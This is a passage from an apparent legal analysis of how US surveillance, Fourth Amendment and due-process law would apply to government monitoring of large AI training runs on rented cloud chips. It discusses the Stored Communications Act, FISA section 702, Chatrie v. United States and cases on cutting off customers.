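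Cloud providers fit the Act fairly well because it covers "remote computing services", which it defines as computer storage or processing offered to the public. In 1986 this meant companies that processed other businesses' payrolls and accounts on large central computers. The Act also mentions content created by processing what a customer sends, which arguably describes an AI model trained on uploaded data. It is less clear whether a negotiated rental of 8,000 chips is a service offered "to the public", and courts have had little reason to decide.

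Hosted AI models, which users reach over the internet, probably fall under the Stored Communications Act too. Pfefferkorn's *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models* argues that users' prompts and the model's answers are both contents of electronic communications, so investigators need a warrant to get them. Courts have long treated what people type into websites as communications, even though only a computer receives it. The federal government also seems to think the Act covers these models, since a Homeland Security agent cited it when applying for a warrant for ChatGPT records, though Pfefferkorn admits the agent may have copied the citation from a standard form.

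If the start-up runs a chatbot on its rented chips, it is both a provider to its users and a customer of the cloud provider, so investigators could approach either company. Justice Department guidance from 2017 told prosecutors to approach the cloud provider's customer first if they could do so without compromising the investigation.

The Act causes two problems for a rule on training runs. First, court orders for usage records require a criminal investigation, and warrants require probable cause of a crime. An agency that only wants to know who is training a large model can't meet either requirement. Second, the Act forbids providers to volunteer customers' records to the government, except in cases such as consent or an emergency. A regulation that required routine reports of training runs might conflict with that ban unless Congress clearly authorised it. The 2024 proposal relied on emergency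 economic powers, and it is doubtful whether those powers would have been enough.

### Directives under section 702

Surveillance under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) still has named targets, but a judge doesn't approve each one. Congress added the section in 2008 so that intelligence agencies could collect the communications of foreigners abroad from American companies. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025), the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence submit rules for choosing targets and handling the results to a special court, which can approve the rules for up to a year. The government can then send companies directives to assist, and its analysts select the individual targets.

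The government had 349,823 such targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), about 200 times the number of ordinary wiretaps. The ratio does not measure abuse, because the two programmes serve different purposes. But the government could not have prepared a separate court application for each target if each application had cost about as much as a wiretap.

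A customer will almost certainly never learn of a directive unless the government uses the results in a legal proceeding. The company can challenge a directive in the special court, as Yahoo did in 2007 under an earlier version of the law. The government asked for fines of $250,000 a day, and Yahoo lost. Customers therefore depend heavily on companies being willing to challenge directives.

Section 702 already covered cloud providers as remote computing services. In April 2024 Congress extended it to any other service provider with access to equipment that is or may be used to carry or store communications, with exceptions for places such as homes, hotels and restaurants. The New York Times reported that month that the change followed a secret court dispute over a data centre used for cloud computing. The wider definition could cover a company that houses other firms' servers but never handles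 their data.

Goitein (2026), a Brennan Center for Justice critic of the programme, told Congress that the change covered "a dizzying range" of American companies and organisations. A proposed amendment would have limited the new category by referring to a classified court opinion. A company reading the amendment still couldn't tell whether it was covered, as Restore the Fourth's *scope of fisa sec 702 ecsp provision narrowed but remains classified* objects.

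Congress then failed to renew the power in 2026. Short extensions moved its expiry from 20 April to 30 April and then to 12 June. CBS News' *Senate fails to extend FISA surveillance program as deadline nears* (2026) reports that seven Republicans joined Democrats to block another extension in a procedural vote. The House also failed to pass an extension on 11 June, according to Roll Call's *House vote puts surveillance authority on path to lapse* (2026). Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, attributes the collapse in Democratic support to President Trump's choice of Bill Pulte, a mortgage official and loyalist, to temporarily lead the intelligence director's office.

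The longer-running dispute is about the messages that the agencies collect when Americans write to a foreign target. The FBI can search for those messages without a warrant. It counted 7,413 such searches in 2025, down from 119,383 in 2022, though Goitein argues that it does not record all of them.

The expiry has changed little for companies so far. The special court reportedly approved a year of collection in March 2026, and the law keeps existing directives in force until they expire. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026) explains that companies keep their protection from lawsuits and that the court can still hold them in contempt for refusing to comply. Collection can continue until 17 March 2027, after which the government would generally need a separate court order for each target.

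In early December, supporters were trying to restore section 702 through the annual defence bill before the new Congress took office. One pending bill would extend section 702 unchanged, while another would require warrants for searches for information about Americans and narrow the definition of a provider.

### Help without a court order

American telephone companies have also helped the government without the orders the law required. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Bush administration began collecting communications in bulk outside FISA because it considered the Act's procedures too burdensome. Several large carriers cooperated, relying on letters that assured them the President had authorised the programme. The former chief executive of Qwest, a smaller carrier, said the company had refused.

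The programme became public in December 2005. Mark Klein, a retired AT&T technician, then produced documents indicating that the company had copied internet traffic in San Francisco and sent it to a room controlled by the National Security Agency. Customers sued AT&T in *Hepting v. AT&T*, and dozens of similar suits followed. The Stored Communications Act alone allows damages of at least $1,000 for each customer whose rights a company knowingly violated, or at least $1 billion for a million customers.

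In July 2006 a federal judge refused to dismiss the case against AT&T. Two years later Congress ended these suits in the same Act that created section 702. The Act required courts to dismiss a case if the Attorney General certified, with substantial evidence, that the company had relied on a written assurance that the programme was lawful and authorised by the President. The trial judge dismissed the suits in 2009, an appeals court upheld the immunity in 2011, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2012.

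Supporters of immunity reasonably argued that the companies had acted on official assurances in an emergency, and that government secrecy prevented them from defending themselves in court. But fear of being sued gave telephone companies one of their few reasons to demand a proper order, and Congress had now shown that it might forgive a company that didn't. A law protecting cloud providers could preserve that reason by granting immunity only when they follow an order that appears valid.

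### Intruders in the interception systems

In October 2024 news organisations reported that hackers linked to the Chinese government had broken into American carriers, including systems the carriers used to handle court-ordered wiretaps. Security researchers call the group Salt Typhoon. In November the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency confirmed that the hackers had stolen customers' call records, obtained private communications of a small number of people, mostly in government or politics, and copied information covered by law enforcement requests. By the end of the year the White House had counted nine affected American companies.

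CALEA requires a carrier employee to activate each wiretap. This guards against officials who act without permission, but does much less against an intruder who already controls part of the network. In Greece in 2004 and 2005, unknown intruders used interception software in Vodafone's switches to tap about 100 mobile phones, including the prime minister's.

In the American case, the hackers also exploited weaknesses unrelated to the interception systems, such as routers that nobody had updated, and they took many call records that carriers would have kept anyway. But a list of wiretap targets is particularly valuable to a foreign intelligence service because it shows which of its agents the FBI suspects. In January 2025 the FCC ruled that CALEA required carriers to secure their networks against intrusions, but it withdrew the ruling that November.

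A monitoring system for training runs would be a similar target, because its usage readings would reveal who was training a large model and how far the run had progressed. A permanent way into customers' encrypted machines would be worse, because an intruder could use it to steal the models themselves. Heim and colleagues wanted cloud providers to protect models from theft, which conflicts directly with a duty to build such an entrance.

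### Forcing a provider to write code

Lu objects to opening customers' encrypted data partly because she argues that a law requiring cloud providers to build decryption tools would violate the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to make people speak.

Her view that the government may demand plain usage figures rests on *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), in which the Supreme Court let Ohio require lawyers to include certain facts about fees in their advertisements. Under that ruling, the government can make a company disclose purely factual and uncontroversial information if the duty is justified and not unduly burdensome. Names, payment details and the amount of computing used should qualify, since providers already record them, but a provider's opinion about whether a model could help with cyberattacks probably would not.

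One objection is that a confidential report to a regulator has little in common with an advertisement, but that difference may help the government, because companies have long filed tax returns and accident reports without much First Amendment difficulty. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court ruled against part of a California reporting law, but that law made social media companies explain how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and disinformation. The decision supports Lu's distinction between facts and contested judgments.

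It is harder to say which figures are plain facts. The start-up's chip-hours come from its bill. The figure for its total operations depends on an estimate of utilisation, which can be wrong by a factor of two. A report that the start-up is training a model may rest on a classifier's probability. A rule could reduce this problem by requiring providers to report the readings and the method used to obtain them, and leaving the conclusion to the government.

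Lu's argument against requiring decryption tools starts from court rulings that computer code can be speech, including encryption code that academics wanted to publish. Lu reasons that a provider's encryption also expresses its views on privacy, so a law that made it write code to defeat the encryption would force it to express the opposite view. The government would then have to show that the law was narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. She thinks the government would fail, because a general backdoor would expose every customer's data to find a few dangerous models, while determined developers could evade it by adding their own encryption or splitting up their work.

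Critics whom Lu cites answer that code which merely operates a machine is not protected speech. This is a serious problem for her argument because the academics in the earlier cases wanted other people to read their code, whereas a decryption tool inside a data centre would have no audience. Lu replies that code can be both functional and expressive, and that providers have made privacy part of their public identity. But a company's advertising does not normally exempt it from a law, and a provider could still tell the public that it opposed the requirement. CALEA has also required carriers to install interception software since the 1990s, and no court has struck it down as compelled speech.

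In the best-known test, a judge ordered Apple in 2016 to write software that would help the FBI unlock an iPhone used by a gunman in San Bernardino, California. Apple objected, partly on First Amendment grounds, but the FBI got into the phone another way before the court ruled on its objections. The government had stressed that it wanted access to only one phone. Lu's tailoring argument is strongest against a backdoor covering every customer and much weaker against an order limited to one phone.

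Even if she is right, the First Amendment claim belongs to the provider. If the provider was willing to write the tool, or wanted to stay on good terms with the government, the start-up would have to rely on other law. CALEA's encryption rule protects customers more dependably because it limits what carriers must do. Under a similar rule, cloud providers would not have to open a customer's encrypted workspace when the customer held the keys.

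### A telecom-style rule for training runs

Under a rule modelled on telephone interception, a cloud provider would keep its normal billing records and would not screen customers for suspicious AI training. Suppose an export-control official has evidence that a start-up in Singapore is hiding a parent company in Shenzhen. The official would apply to a judge or another body independent of the investigation. The application would name the start-up and the licence requirement it may have broken, specify the data sought, such as chip counts and hourly utilisation, and explain why public records and direct questions were not enough.

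The order might last 30 days. One of the provider's employees would turn on the extra measurements for that customer and turn them off when the order ended. The government would pay, and at the average price of a wiretap, the bill would be about 0.4% of a $23 million rental. The government would need a warrant to obtain the start-up's code and data. The start-up would receive notice within 90 days of the end of the order and could challenge what the official had done. The provider would have immunity only if it had stayed within the order.

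This would protect customers much better than the banking model, but it would find fewer unknown training runs. An official has to suspect someone before applying for an order, and a 60-day run could finish before anyone suspected it. Outside export controls, the official would usually have no violation to investigate either. Congress could change that by requiring developers themselves to register runs above a threshold. An official could then seek an order against a company suspected of failing to register.

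Investigators would probably also ask for orders without a named target. Police already use "reverse" warrants, which require a company to identify everyone connected with a place or a search term. Pfefferkorn notes that requests to identify everyone near a crime scene grew to more than a quarter of all the American warrants Google received, until the company changed how it stored location data. The equivalent here would be a demand for the names of all customers who had used more than 5,000 chips in the past month. If the rule forbade such demands, the government would have to get its first clue from developers' registrations, informants or its own investigations.

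## When a provider's search counts as the government's search

If the government demanded the names of all customers who had rented more than 5,000 chips, the provider's own staff would search its database and hand over a list. The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches only by the government, so a customer who objects must show that the government was responsible for the search. This is easy when an official has demanded particular records, but harder when the provider searches before any official asks and then reports what it finds. The customer must also show that it had a protected interest in the information. Even if the customer shows both, the government can win if the search was reasonable.

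### When a private search becomes official

The Supreme Court has held that the Fourth Amendment does not cover private searches since *Burdeau v. McDowell* (1921), when it let federal prosecutors use papers that private parties had stolen from a man's office. But the Amendment does apply when a private party acts as the government's instrument, as in *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989).

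Federal rules required railways to take blood and urine samples from crews after major accidents and allowed them to test employees after lesser incidents. The Court held that the Fourth Amendment applied even to the optional tests, which the government had argued were private, because the government had sufficiently encouraged and participated in them. The rules overrode state laws and union contracts that might have prevented testing, and railways could not bargain away their power to test. Employees who refused a test had to leave duty, and the government had claimed a right to some of the results.

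A rule on AI training could make a provider's search count as the government's without ordering the provider to search. Suppose Congress says that providers "may" screen customers for large training runs, cancels contract terms that forbid the screening, protects providers from lawsuits and asks for the results. Under *Skinner*, a start-up that was screened would have a good argument that the government had searched it.

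The Court gave no general test, and the federal appeals courts, each covering a region called a "circuit", have developed several. According to Lu, the Fifth, Ninth and Eleventh Circuits ask whether the government knew of the search and acquiesced in it, and whether the searcher meant to help the government or serve its own ends. The First Circuit weighs similar factors, including how much control the government had. The Sixth Circuit finds state action if the searcher performed a public function, the government compelled the search, or the two cooperated closely enough.

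Companies have easily shown a private motive. In *United States v. Bebris* (2021), the Seventh Circuit accepted Facebook's brief statement that it had an independent business purpose for scanning its platform. A cloud provider could point to its terms of service, which already forbid illegal and harmful uses. But large companies often have several motives, and Lu finds little case law on mixed ones. If a provider screened customers partly to protect its reputation and partly because a law required the screening, a court might consider it a private actor under a test of motive but a government agent under a test of compulsion.

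### Reporting what a provider finds

The closest precedents concern images of child sexual abuse. Federal law requires online companies that know of such images to report them to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), a non-profit clearing house. The law does not require companies to search for the images, but many do so by hash matching. Software reduces each file to a short string of characters, its "hash", and compares it with the hashes of known images.

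In *United States v. Miller*, a 2020 case unrelated to the bank case of the same name, Google's software matched two files in a Kentucky man's email account to known images of child sexual abuse. Google reported the files, and a detective opened them without a warrant. The Sixth Circuit held that Google had not acted for the government. As Lu explains, the law required Google to report such images if it found them, but not to scan for them. Google also had its own reasons to scan. The Fourth Circuit has observed that users would probably leave a service known as a safe haven for such images.

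Even after a lawful private search, the government generally may not look further than the private party did. In *Miller*, the Sixth Circuit asked whether there was a "virtual certainty" that the detective would learn nothing more than Google's scan had revealed. The defendant did not dispute that hash matching was almost perfectly reliable, so the court upheld the detective's viewing of the files.

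The Ninth Circuit took the opposite view in *United States v. Luke Wilson* (2021). No Google employee had opened Wilson's attachments, so the officer who opened them learned more than Google had. Even if an employee had once viewed identical images from someone else's account, Wilson had his own privacy interest in his files. The Second Circuit later agreed in *United States v. Maher* that police needed a warrant to open a file that Google had only matched, although the match might well have justified one. The Eleventh Circuit sided with the Sixth in *United States v. Richard Brillhart* (9 July 2026), so the appeals courts remain divided.

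A provider's report of a training run would be weaker evidence than a hash match. In the earlier example of 10,000 screened jobs, about three-quarters of the classifier's flags were wrong. An official who opened a flagged customer's files would therefore learn much that the classifier had not revealed, and the government could not claim virtual certainty even in the Sixth Circuit. Lu reaches a similar conclusion about automated flags that no employee has checked. It would help the government if the provider's employees checked the flags first, but the more a provider checks only for the government's benefit, the more it looks like the government's agent.

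*United States v. Ackerman* (2016) raises a problem for any central office that receives such reports. AOL's software matched one of four images attached to an email and sent the whole email to NCMEC, where an analyst opened all four. The Tenth Circuit, in an opinion by then-Judge Neil Gorsuch, held that NCMEC was a governmental body or agent because of the special powers and duties Congress had given it, and that the analyst had gone beyond AOL's search by opening the email and the other three images. If cloud providers pooled their reports in a private clearing house, as Heim and colleagues suggest, the clearing house could become a government agent in the same way.

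### Requiring a provider to look

These cases suggest that legislators can require a provider to report without making it a government agent, as long as the provider remains free to decide whether to search. Lu concludes that the 2024 proposal would not have made the provider an agent, because it covered training runs the provider knew about and did not order the provider to scan for them.

Her conclusion is plausible for deliberate reports of known facts, but the proposal also made it a violation for a provider not to report what it "should know". A provider that feared a $46 million penalty might install a classifier. The government could say that the provider had chosen to search, while a customer could answer, relying on *Skinner*, that the threat of the penalty had forced it to. No court has decided how much pressure of this kind turns a duty to report into a duty to search.

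The export rule of November 2026 goes further by requiring "robust due diligence" into who owns a customer, but providers can do this by asking questions and checking company records, without examining the customer's computing. A law that required every provider to run a training classifier would clearly require such an examination. Lu argues that providers could hardly claim a purely private reason for detailed monitoring that began only after a law demanded it.

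This gives governments an awkward incentive to put vague pressure on providers instead of openly ordering monitoring by statute. Such pressure may achieve much the same monitoring without giving customers the constitutional claim that a statute would give them. A customer might therefore be better protected under the stricter law.

When the government compels a provider to report information, it is making a government demand, even if the search that produced the information was private. If the provider passes on only what it already had, the customer's case depends mainly on whether the customer had a protected interest in that information.

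### From phone towers to Google's location records

Under the third-party doctrine, people generally have no Fourth Amendment protection for information they voluntarily give to a company. The Supreme Court developed the doctrine for bank records in 1976 and extended it to dialled telephone numbers in 1979. Two decisions about mobile phones have since limited it.

Police suspected Timothy Carpenter of robbing a string of Radio Shack shops. With a court order but no warrant, they obtained records of the cell towers his phone had connected to, which gave his approximate location about 101 times a day. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held five to four that obtaining seven days of such records was a search. The records revealed far more about his life than bank slips or dialled numbers would have, and he had not really chosen to share them, because people can hardly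 live without a phone and a phone creates the records automatically. The Court called its decision narrow and left the older cases standing.

The Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026) extended this protection to much shorter periods. In May 2019 a man stole $195,000 from a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia. Police had no suspect, so they obtained a "geofence" warrant requiring Google to find phones that had been nearby. Google's Location History service logged a user's position about every two minutes, to within roughly 20 metres. Google first supplied anonymous data on 19 users who had been within 150 metres of the credit union in the hour around the robbery. Police picked nine and received two hours of location data on each, including movements outside that radius. They then had Google name three, including Okello Chatrie.

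On 29 June 2026, the Court held six to three that the police had conducted a search. Justice Kagan, writing for five justices, rejected the government's argument that two hours of data were too little to matter. The government also argued that Chatrie had chosen to turn on Location History. Kagan answered that almost everything people do on a phone requires a similar choice, and that they do not give up their privacy by using a phone in ordinary ways. She compared the location records to emails, documents, photographs and calendars, which a user "reasonably views as his own" even on Google's servers.

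Justice Gorsuch agreed with the result but would have based it on property. Chatrie could edit, export and delete his location data, and Google had promised to keep others out, so Gorsuch considered the data his "effects", which the Fourth Amendment protects by name. He also thought, citing *Skinner*, that the government had searched them by making Google look through them on its behalf.

The Court did not decide whether the warrant was valid. It sent the case back to the Fourth Circuit to determine whether the warrant was specific enough and supported by probable cause at each of the three steps. Justices Jackson and Sotomayor would have held that the warrant failed at the second and third steps, because the police could choose which users to examine more closely without returning to a judge. The Fourth Circuit can also reconsider whether prosecutors may use the evidence even if the warrant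 was invalid, because the police relied on it in good faith. Most of its judges previously ruled against Chatrie on that point, so his conviction may well stand.

Justice Alito, joined in part by Justices Thomas and Barrett, dissented. He argued that Chatrie had voluntarily given Google his location and accepted the risk that Google would disclose it. He also thought the Court should not have taken the case, since Google had moved Location History onto users' devices in July 2025 and could no longer answer such warrants. He saw no clear reason to protect two hours of location data but not bank records, which can reveal a person's doctors, religion and politics. Barrett wrote separately that she accepted *Carpenter* but did not think it covered data Chatrie had volunteered about his public movements.

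Commentators disagree about how far the decision reaches. Dorf on Law's *Breaking Down Chatrie v. US, the Supreme Court’s Landmark Fourth Amendment Decision* (2026) calls it a "massive victory for digital privacy" that sharply limits the third-party doctrine. In *The Fourth Amendment Moves to the Cloud*, WilmerHale, a law firm that filed a brief supporting neither side, expects courts to protect other cloud-stored material that users treat as their own, but notes that the rulings on bank records and dialled numbers remain good law. The ACLU of Massachusetts welcomed the decision but acknowledges that the passage on emails and documents was not part of the holding and does not bind lower courts.

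### A company's computing and a person's movements

The start-up would find it harder than Chatrie to claim a privacy interest. The cell-tower and Google records showed where people slept, worshipped and saw their doctors, but a record that a company used 8,000 chips on a Tuesday does not. The start-up also negotiated a contract for the chips and knew that the provider would count its usage. The Court was talking about people's daily lives, although a modern company may need cloud computing as much as a person needs a phone.

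Corporations also cannot claim the same right to privacy as individuals, as the Supreme Court said in *United States v. Morton Salt Co.* (1950). Under that decision, an agency can demand a company's business records if it has authority to investigate, its demand is not too vague, and the records are reasonably relevant. This is far less than a warrant requires, and the agency does not have to suspect a crime.

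But companies have some Fourth Amendment protection, and much of the reasoning in *Chatrie* does not depend on how intimate the information is. A start-up's unpublished model belongs to it as much as a phone user's calendar belongs to the user, and may be worth far more. Training data can also contain other people's medical or financial records. Lu thinks this helps the customer's case, although patients in a hospital's dataset would have their own privacy interests, which the start-up might not be able to assert for them.

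Foreign customers, the main targets of the American rules, may have no Fourth Amendment claim. In *United States v. Verdugo-Urquidez* (1990), the Supreme Court held that the Fourth Amendment did not protect a Mexican citizen's homes in Mexico from a search by American agents. A claim by a Chinese-owned company training a model in Malaysia would probably fail for the same reason. The outcome would be less certain if the company rented machines in Virginia, because the search would then take place in the United States.

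### The provider's right to object

Even if the start-up has no protected interest in a record, the provider may have one, because the record belongs to the provider. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), hotel owners challenged a city ordinance that required them to keep records of their guests and show those records to any police officer on demand. An owner who refused could be jailed for up to six months.

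The Supreme Court struck down the inspection rule five to four. It held that owners must be able to ask a neutral decision-maker to review a demand before they face punishment for refusing it. The city could meet this requirement with an administrative subpoena. An official can issue one without showing probable cause, and the owner can contest it in court. If the police feared that an owner would alter the register, they could guard it until the review was done. The owners had not challenged the duty to keep the records.

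*Patel* would matter under a law like California's vetoed SB 1047, which would have required operators of computing clusters to give customer records to the Attorney General on request. A provider could have argued that the law had to let it contest a request before paying a fine. But *Patel* does not require anyone to tell the customer, and a provider that wants good relations with the government may never object.

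The Court has long made an exception for a few closely regulated industries. In *New York v. Burger* (1987), it allowed police to inspect a car dismantler's junkyard without a warrant. Such inspections must serve a substantial government interest and be necessary to the regulatory scheme. The law must also give businesses notice of what to expect and limit the inspectors' discretion. The majority in *Patel* counted only four such industries: alcohol sales, firearms dealing, mining and car junkyards. It refused to add hotels, partly because running a hotel poses no clear and significant risk to the public.

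Cloud computing does not fit easily into this group, since most of it is ordinary business such as hosting websites. A government would have a better argument about large-scale AI training, particularly if Congress had first created a licensing system for it. Licensing providers might reduce their protection against inspections without reducing the start-up's interest in its own code. If developers themselves needed licences, the start-up would be the regulated business. No court has decided whether either industry qualifies.

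### Billing records

Customers have almost no Fourth Amendment claim to the provider's billing records, which closely resemble the bank records in the 1976 case. Lu concludes that the third-party doctrine covers transactional data, including how much computing a customer bought. Several appeals courts have said it also covers the internet addresses from which customers log in.

*Chatrie* changes little here. Even the property approach of Gorsuch, the third-party doctrine's harshest critic on the Court, would not obviously help the start-up, because it cannot edit or delete the provider's copy of a bill. An agency could probably obtain the names of everyone who had rented more than 5,000 chips without violating the customers' Fourth Amendment rights. It would still need authority under the Stored Communications Act or another statute, and the provider could insist on review under *Patel*.

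### Utilisation readings

Lu also argues that usage logs fall outside the Fourth Amendment because providers collect them routinely to run their businesses. This argument is persuasive for an hourly average of how busy the chips were but less so for more detailed readings, and *Chatrie* weakens it further. The phone company in *Carpenter* had also collected its tower records for ordinary business reasons, but the Court still protected them because of what they revealed.

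In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), the Supreme Court held that police searched a house when they measured its heat from the street with a thermal imager. In *Naperville Smart Meter Awareness v. City of Naperville* (2018), the Seventh Circuit applied similar reasoning to a city utility's electricity meters and held that collecting a household's usage every 15 minutes was a search, because the data could show what people were doing at home. But the court found the search reasonable, partly because the city was not looking for crimes. It warned that more frequent readings might change the result.

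A provider's power and chip readings can similarly show whether a customer is training a model, and researchers have used very fine physical signals to recover parts of the model itself. But *Kyllo* and *Naperville* both concerned homes, which get the strongest protection, whereas a data centre belongs to the provider. The start-up could reply that it rented exclusive use of the machines, much as a hotel guest rents a room, and that it consults the readings to manage its own work. That would make the readings a little more like Chatrie's location history, although the start-up could not edit them.

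Courts would most likely draw the line based on how much detail the readings contain, but none has ruled on readings from rented AI chips. A law could reduce the uncertainty by limiting routine reports to coarse figures that providers already collect. Installing new sensors because the government wanted them would weaken the government's position, since the provider would look more like its agent and the readings would probably reveal more.

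### Code, data and encryption

The customer's claim is strongest for its code and data. Lu argues that a provider compelled to open them would become a government agent, because providers do not do this now and have designed their services to prevent it. She also argues that encryption, like a locked briefcase, shows that the customer expects privacy and makes that expectation reasonable. One federal trial court has compared encrypted files to objects in opaque containers.

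The legal scholar Orin Kerr disagreed in a 2001 article, *The Fourth Amendment in Cyberspace*. He argued that the Fourth Amendment controls how the government obtains information but does not stop it from making sense of what it already has. If agents lawfully obtain a letter in a foreign language, they can translate it without a warrant, and Kerr thought decrypting a lawfully obtained file was no different. Critics whom Lu cites reply that a translator needs only general knowledge, while a modern encryption key is practically impossible to guess and works as a lock that keeps others out.

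The critics are right that encryption excludes people in a way that a foreign language does not. But Kerr's argument allows for other reasons to protect a file, and *Chatrie* provides one. If the start-up's files are its own even on someone else's servers, the government needs a justification for obtaining them, encrypted or not. The disagreement then matters mostly when agents already hold an encrypted copy, for example after a lawful wiretap.

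In 2025, Lu could find no ruling on whether cloud customers had a reasonable expectation of privacy in encrypted data. The law has since moved closer to her view. Daigle Law Group's *Hash Hits, Human Eyes, and the Limits of Private Search* (2026) reports that the Fourth Circuit recognised a privacy interest in files in a private cloud account in *United States v. Lowers*, another case about abuse images. No court has yet applied this to a company's training data or model, or to a law that requires a provider to inspect them.

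The provider's terms of service could still weaken the start-up's claim. In *United States v. Bohannon* (2020), a federal trial court held that a user had consented to Microsoft's scanning of his online folders by accepting its terms. But in *Warshak*, the Sixth Circuit held that email users kept their privacy even though the provider had reserved a right of access. Lu notes that the main cloud providers tell customers that they control their own data, and do not warn them of monitoring for law enforcement. A regulation could require them to tell customers the opposite in a new clause. Kerr argues that terms of service should not decide whether someone consented to a government search, which supports the customer's side.

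### Searching everyone to find a few

A provider that ran a classifier on every customer would search many innocent companies' work to find a few large training runs. The Fifth Circuit objected to this kind of search in *United States v. Smith* (2024), holding that a geofence warrant was an unconstitutional "general warrant" because Google had to search the records of 592 million accounts without a suspect. The Supreme Court did not decide this point in *Chatrie*.

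State courts have disagreed about a similar technique, in which police ask Google who searched for a particular address. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Reverse Warrants and the Fourth Amendment* (2026), Colorado's highest court found the scope of such a warrant reasonable because narrow search terms kept the intrusion small, even though Google had to query its whole database. The court did not decide whether the police had probable cause, and it allowed the evidence because they had relied on the warrant in good faith. In a Pennsylvania case, *Commonwealth v. Kurtz*, the lead opinion found no privacy interest in ordinary internet searches. A classifier that used only chip readings and reported nothing about most customers would fit the Colorado reasoning fairly well. It would be harder to defend in the Fifth Circuit if the readings were protected.

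As Lawfare notes, a search only has to be reasonable. The government would probably argue that monitoring AI training does not require warrants, and *Skinner* would support that argument. The Court held that the railway tests were searches but upheld them without warrants or suspicion of particular workers, because the tests were meant to prevent accidents and requiring a warrant each time would have defeated that purpose. Railway workers also knew that they had chosen a dangerous and closely supervised job.

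The Court limited this exception in *Ferguson v. City of Charleston* (2001), where a public hospital had tested pregnant patients for cocaine and given positive results to the police. The hospital said it wanted to get the women into treatment, but the threat of prosecution was central to the programme, and the Court held that the tests were unreasonable without the patients' consent. A safety agency that collected chip readings to learn about large training runs, and kept them from prosecutors, would be closer to the railway case, while monitoring for export violations that carry up to 20 years in prison would be closer to *Ferguson*.

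## Refusing or cutting off a customer

Losing its chips could end the start-up's business, whereas a search may only expose some of its secrets. Supporters of cloud regulation see the ease of cutting off customers as an advantage, though *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)* (Heim and Egan, 2023) advised the Commerce Department to restrict particular companies of concern rather than whole countries. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) calls for making shutdowns even easier, with hardware that could stop a large cluster remotely or automatically once it exceeds a threshold.

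Suppose the start-up loses access to its 8,000 chips on day 20 of its 60-day run. BIS may have ordered the provider to cut the start-up off. An official may have phoned the provider and hinted that it should. Or the provider may have acted on a warning from its own software, without hearing from anyone in government. The start-up's loss is the same in each case, but its constitutional claim is fairly strong against the order, doubtful against the phone call and usually hopeless against the provider's own decision.

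### When the government orders it

The Fifth Amendment forbids the federal government to take a person's liberty or property without due process, and courts apply this to companies too. The start-up would first have to show that its liberty or property was at stake. A rental already under way is a contract right, which courts generally treat as property. The Constitution doesn't protect the hope of getting a contract, so a company that has only asked for a quotation has no property right in the rental.

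Courts then decide how much procedure the government owes by using a test that Powell (1976), in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, set out for the Supreme Court. George Eldridge had received disability benefits since 1968. In 1972 a state agency wrote to him that he no longer seemed disabled, gave its reasons and offered him time to send more evidence. He disagreed in writing, the benefits stopped, and he sued, arguing that he should have had a hearing first. The Court weighed three factors:

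- the private interest at stake
- the risk that the existing procedure will take it away by mistake, and how far extra safeguards would reduce that risk
- the government's interest, including the cost and trouble of the extra safeguards

Eldridge lost because he would have received back pay if he had won a later appeal, his case depended mostly on written medical reports, and hearings for everyone would have been expensive. The Court had required a full hearing before a temporary loss only once, for welfare recipients who might have had nothing else to live on. Powell accepted that a wait of more than a year could cause real hardship. Justice Brennan, dissenting, pointed out that Eldridge's family had lost their home to foreclosure and had to sleep in one bed.

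The closest precedent for a cloud customer is the D.C. Circuit's *Ralls Corp. v. Committee on Foreign Inv. in U.S.* (2014). Ralls, an American company owned by two Chinese nationals, had bought four companies in Oregon to build wind farms near a US Navy installation. It did not notify the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) until after the purchase. CFIUS is a group of federal agencies that reviews foreign purchases for security risks. In 2012 President Obama ordered Ralls to sell the companies.

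Ralls had met officials, answered their questions and submitted its own evidence, but nobody had told it what evidence it needed to rebut. The D.C. Circuit held that due process required notice of the official action, access to the unclassified evidence behind it and a chance to rebut that evidence. National security justified withholding only the classified evidence. The court ruled this way even though it wasn't sure a fairer procedure would have changed the President's decision.

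If BIS ordered a provider to drop the start-up without disclosing any evidence, the start-up could make much the same argument. It would have more money at stake, $23 million in rental against Ralls's $6 million property, but a ruling like *Ralls* would help it less than that difference implies. The law firm Akin Gump's *Court Orders CFIUS to Increase Transparency but Rejects Review of Presidential Determination* says that the President can still block a deal on classified grounds without giving a rationale, and that courts cannot review the President's judgment of the security risk. The process was also slow. vLex's *US Government Produces Unclassified Documents in Litigation Regarding CFIUS Review* reports that the government gave Ralls 3,487 pages of unclassified documents in November 2014. That was more than two years after the President's order, and the start-up's whole run lasts 60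 days.

The start-up's property right might also be weaker. *Bringing More Due Process to CFIUS* (Wakeman, 2014) explains that Ralls won partly because it already owned the companies when the review began. The court contrasted this with *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981), in which a company's claim on frozen Iranian assets was too contingent to count as property. If the start-up's data centre held its chips under a licence that BIS could revoke, the government might argue that the rental was contingent too.

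Under the export rules, the exporter or data centre, not the customer, applies for a licence. In *O'Bannon v. Town Court Nursing Center* (1980), officials withdrew a nursing home's right to receive public funds, and the residents, who would probably have to move, demanded a hearing. The Supreme Court refused because the government had acted against the home and affected the residents only indirectly. BIS could make the same argument about a customer that lost its chips because a data centre failed to get a licence. A customer could much more easily challenge an order that named it.

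Congress has also exempted decisions under the Export Control Reform Act from the Administrative Procedure Act, the usual basis for challenging an agency's reasoning in federal court. A customer can still raise constitutional objections or argue that BIS plainly exceeded its powers, but it generally can't win by showing that the agency weighed the evidence badly.

### When an official leans on the provider

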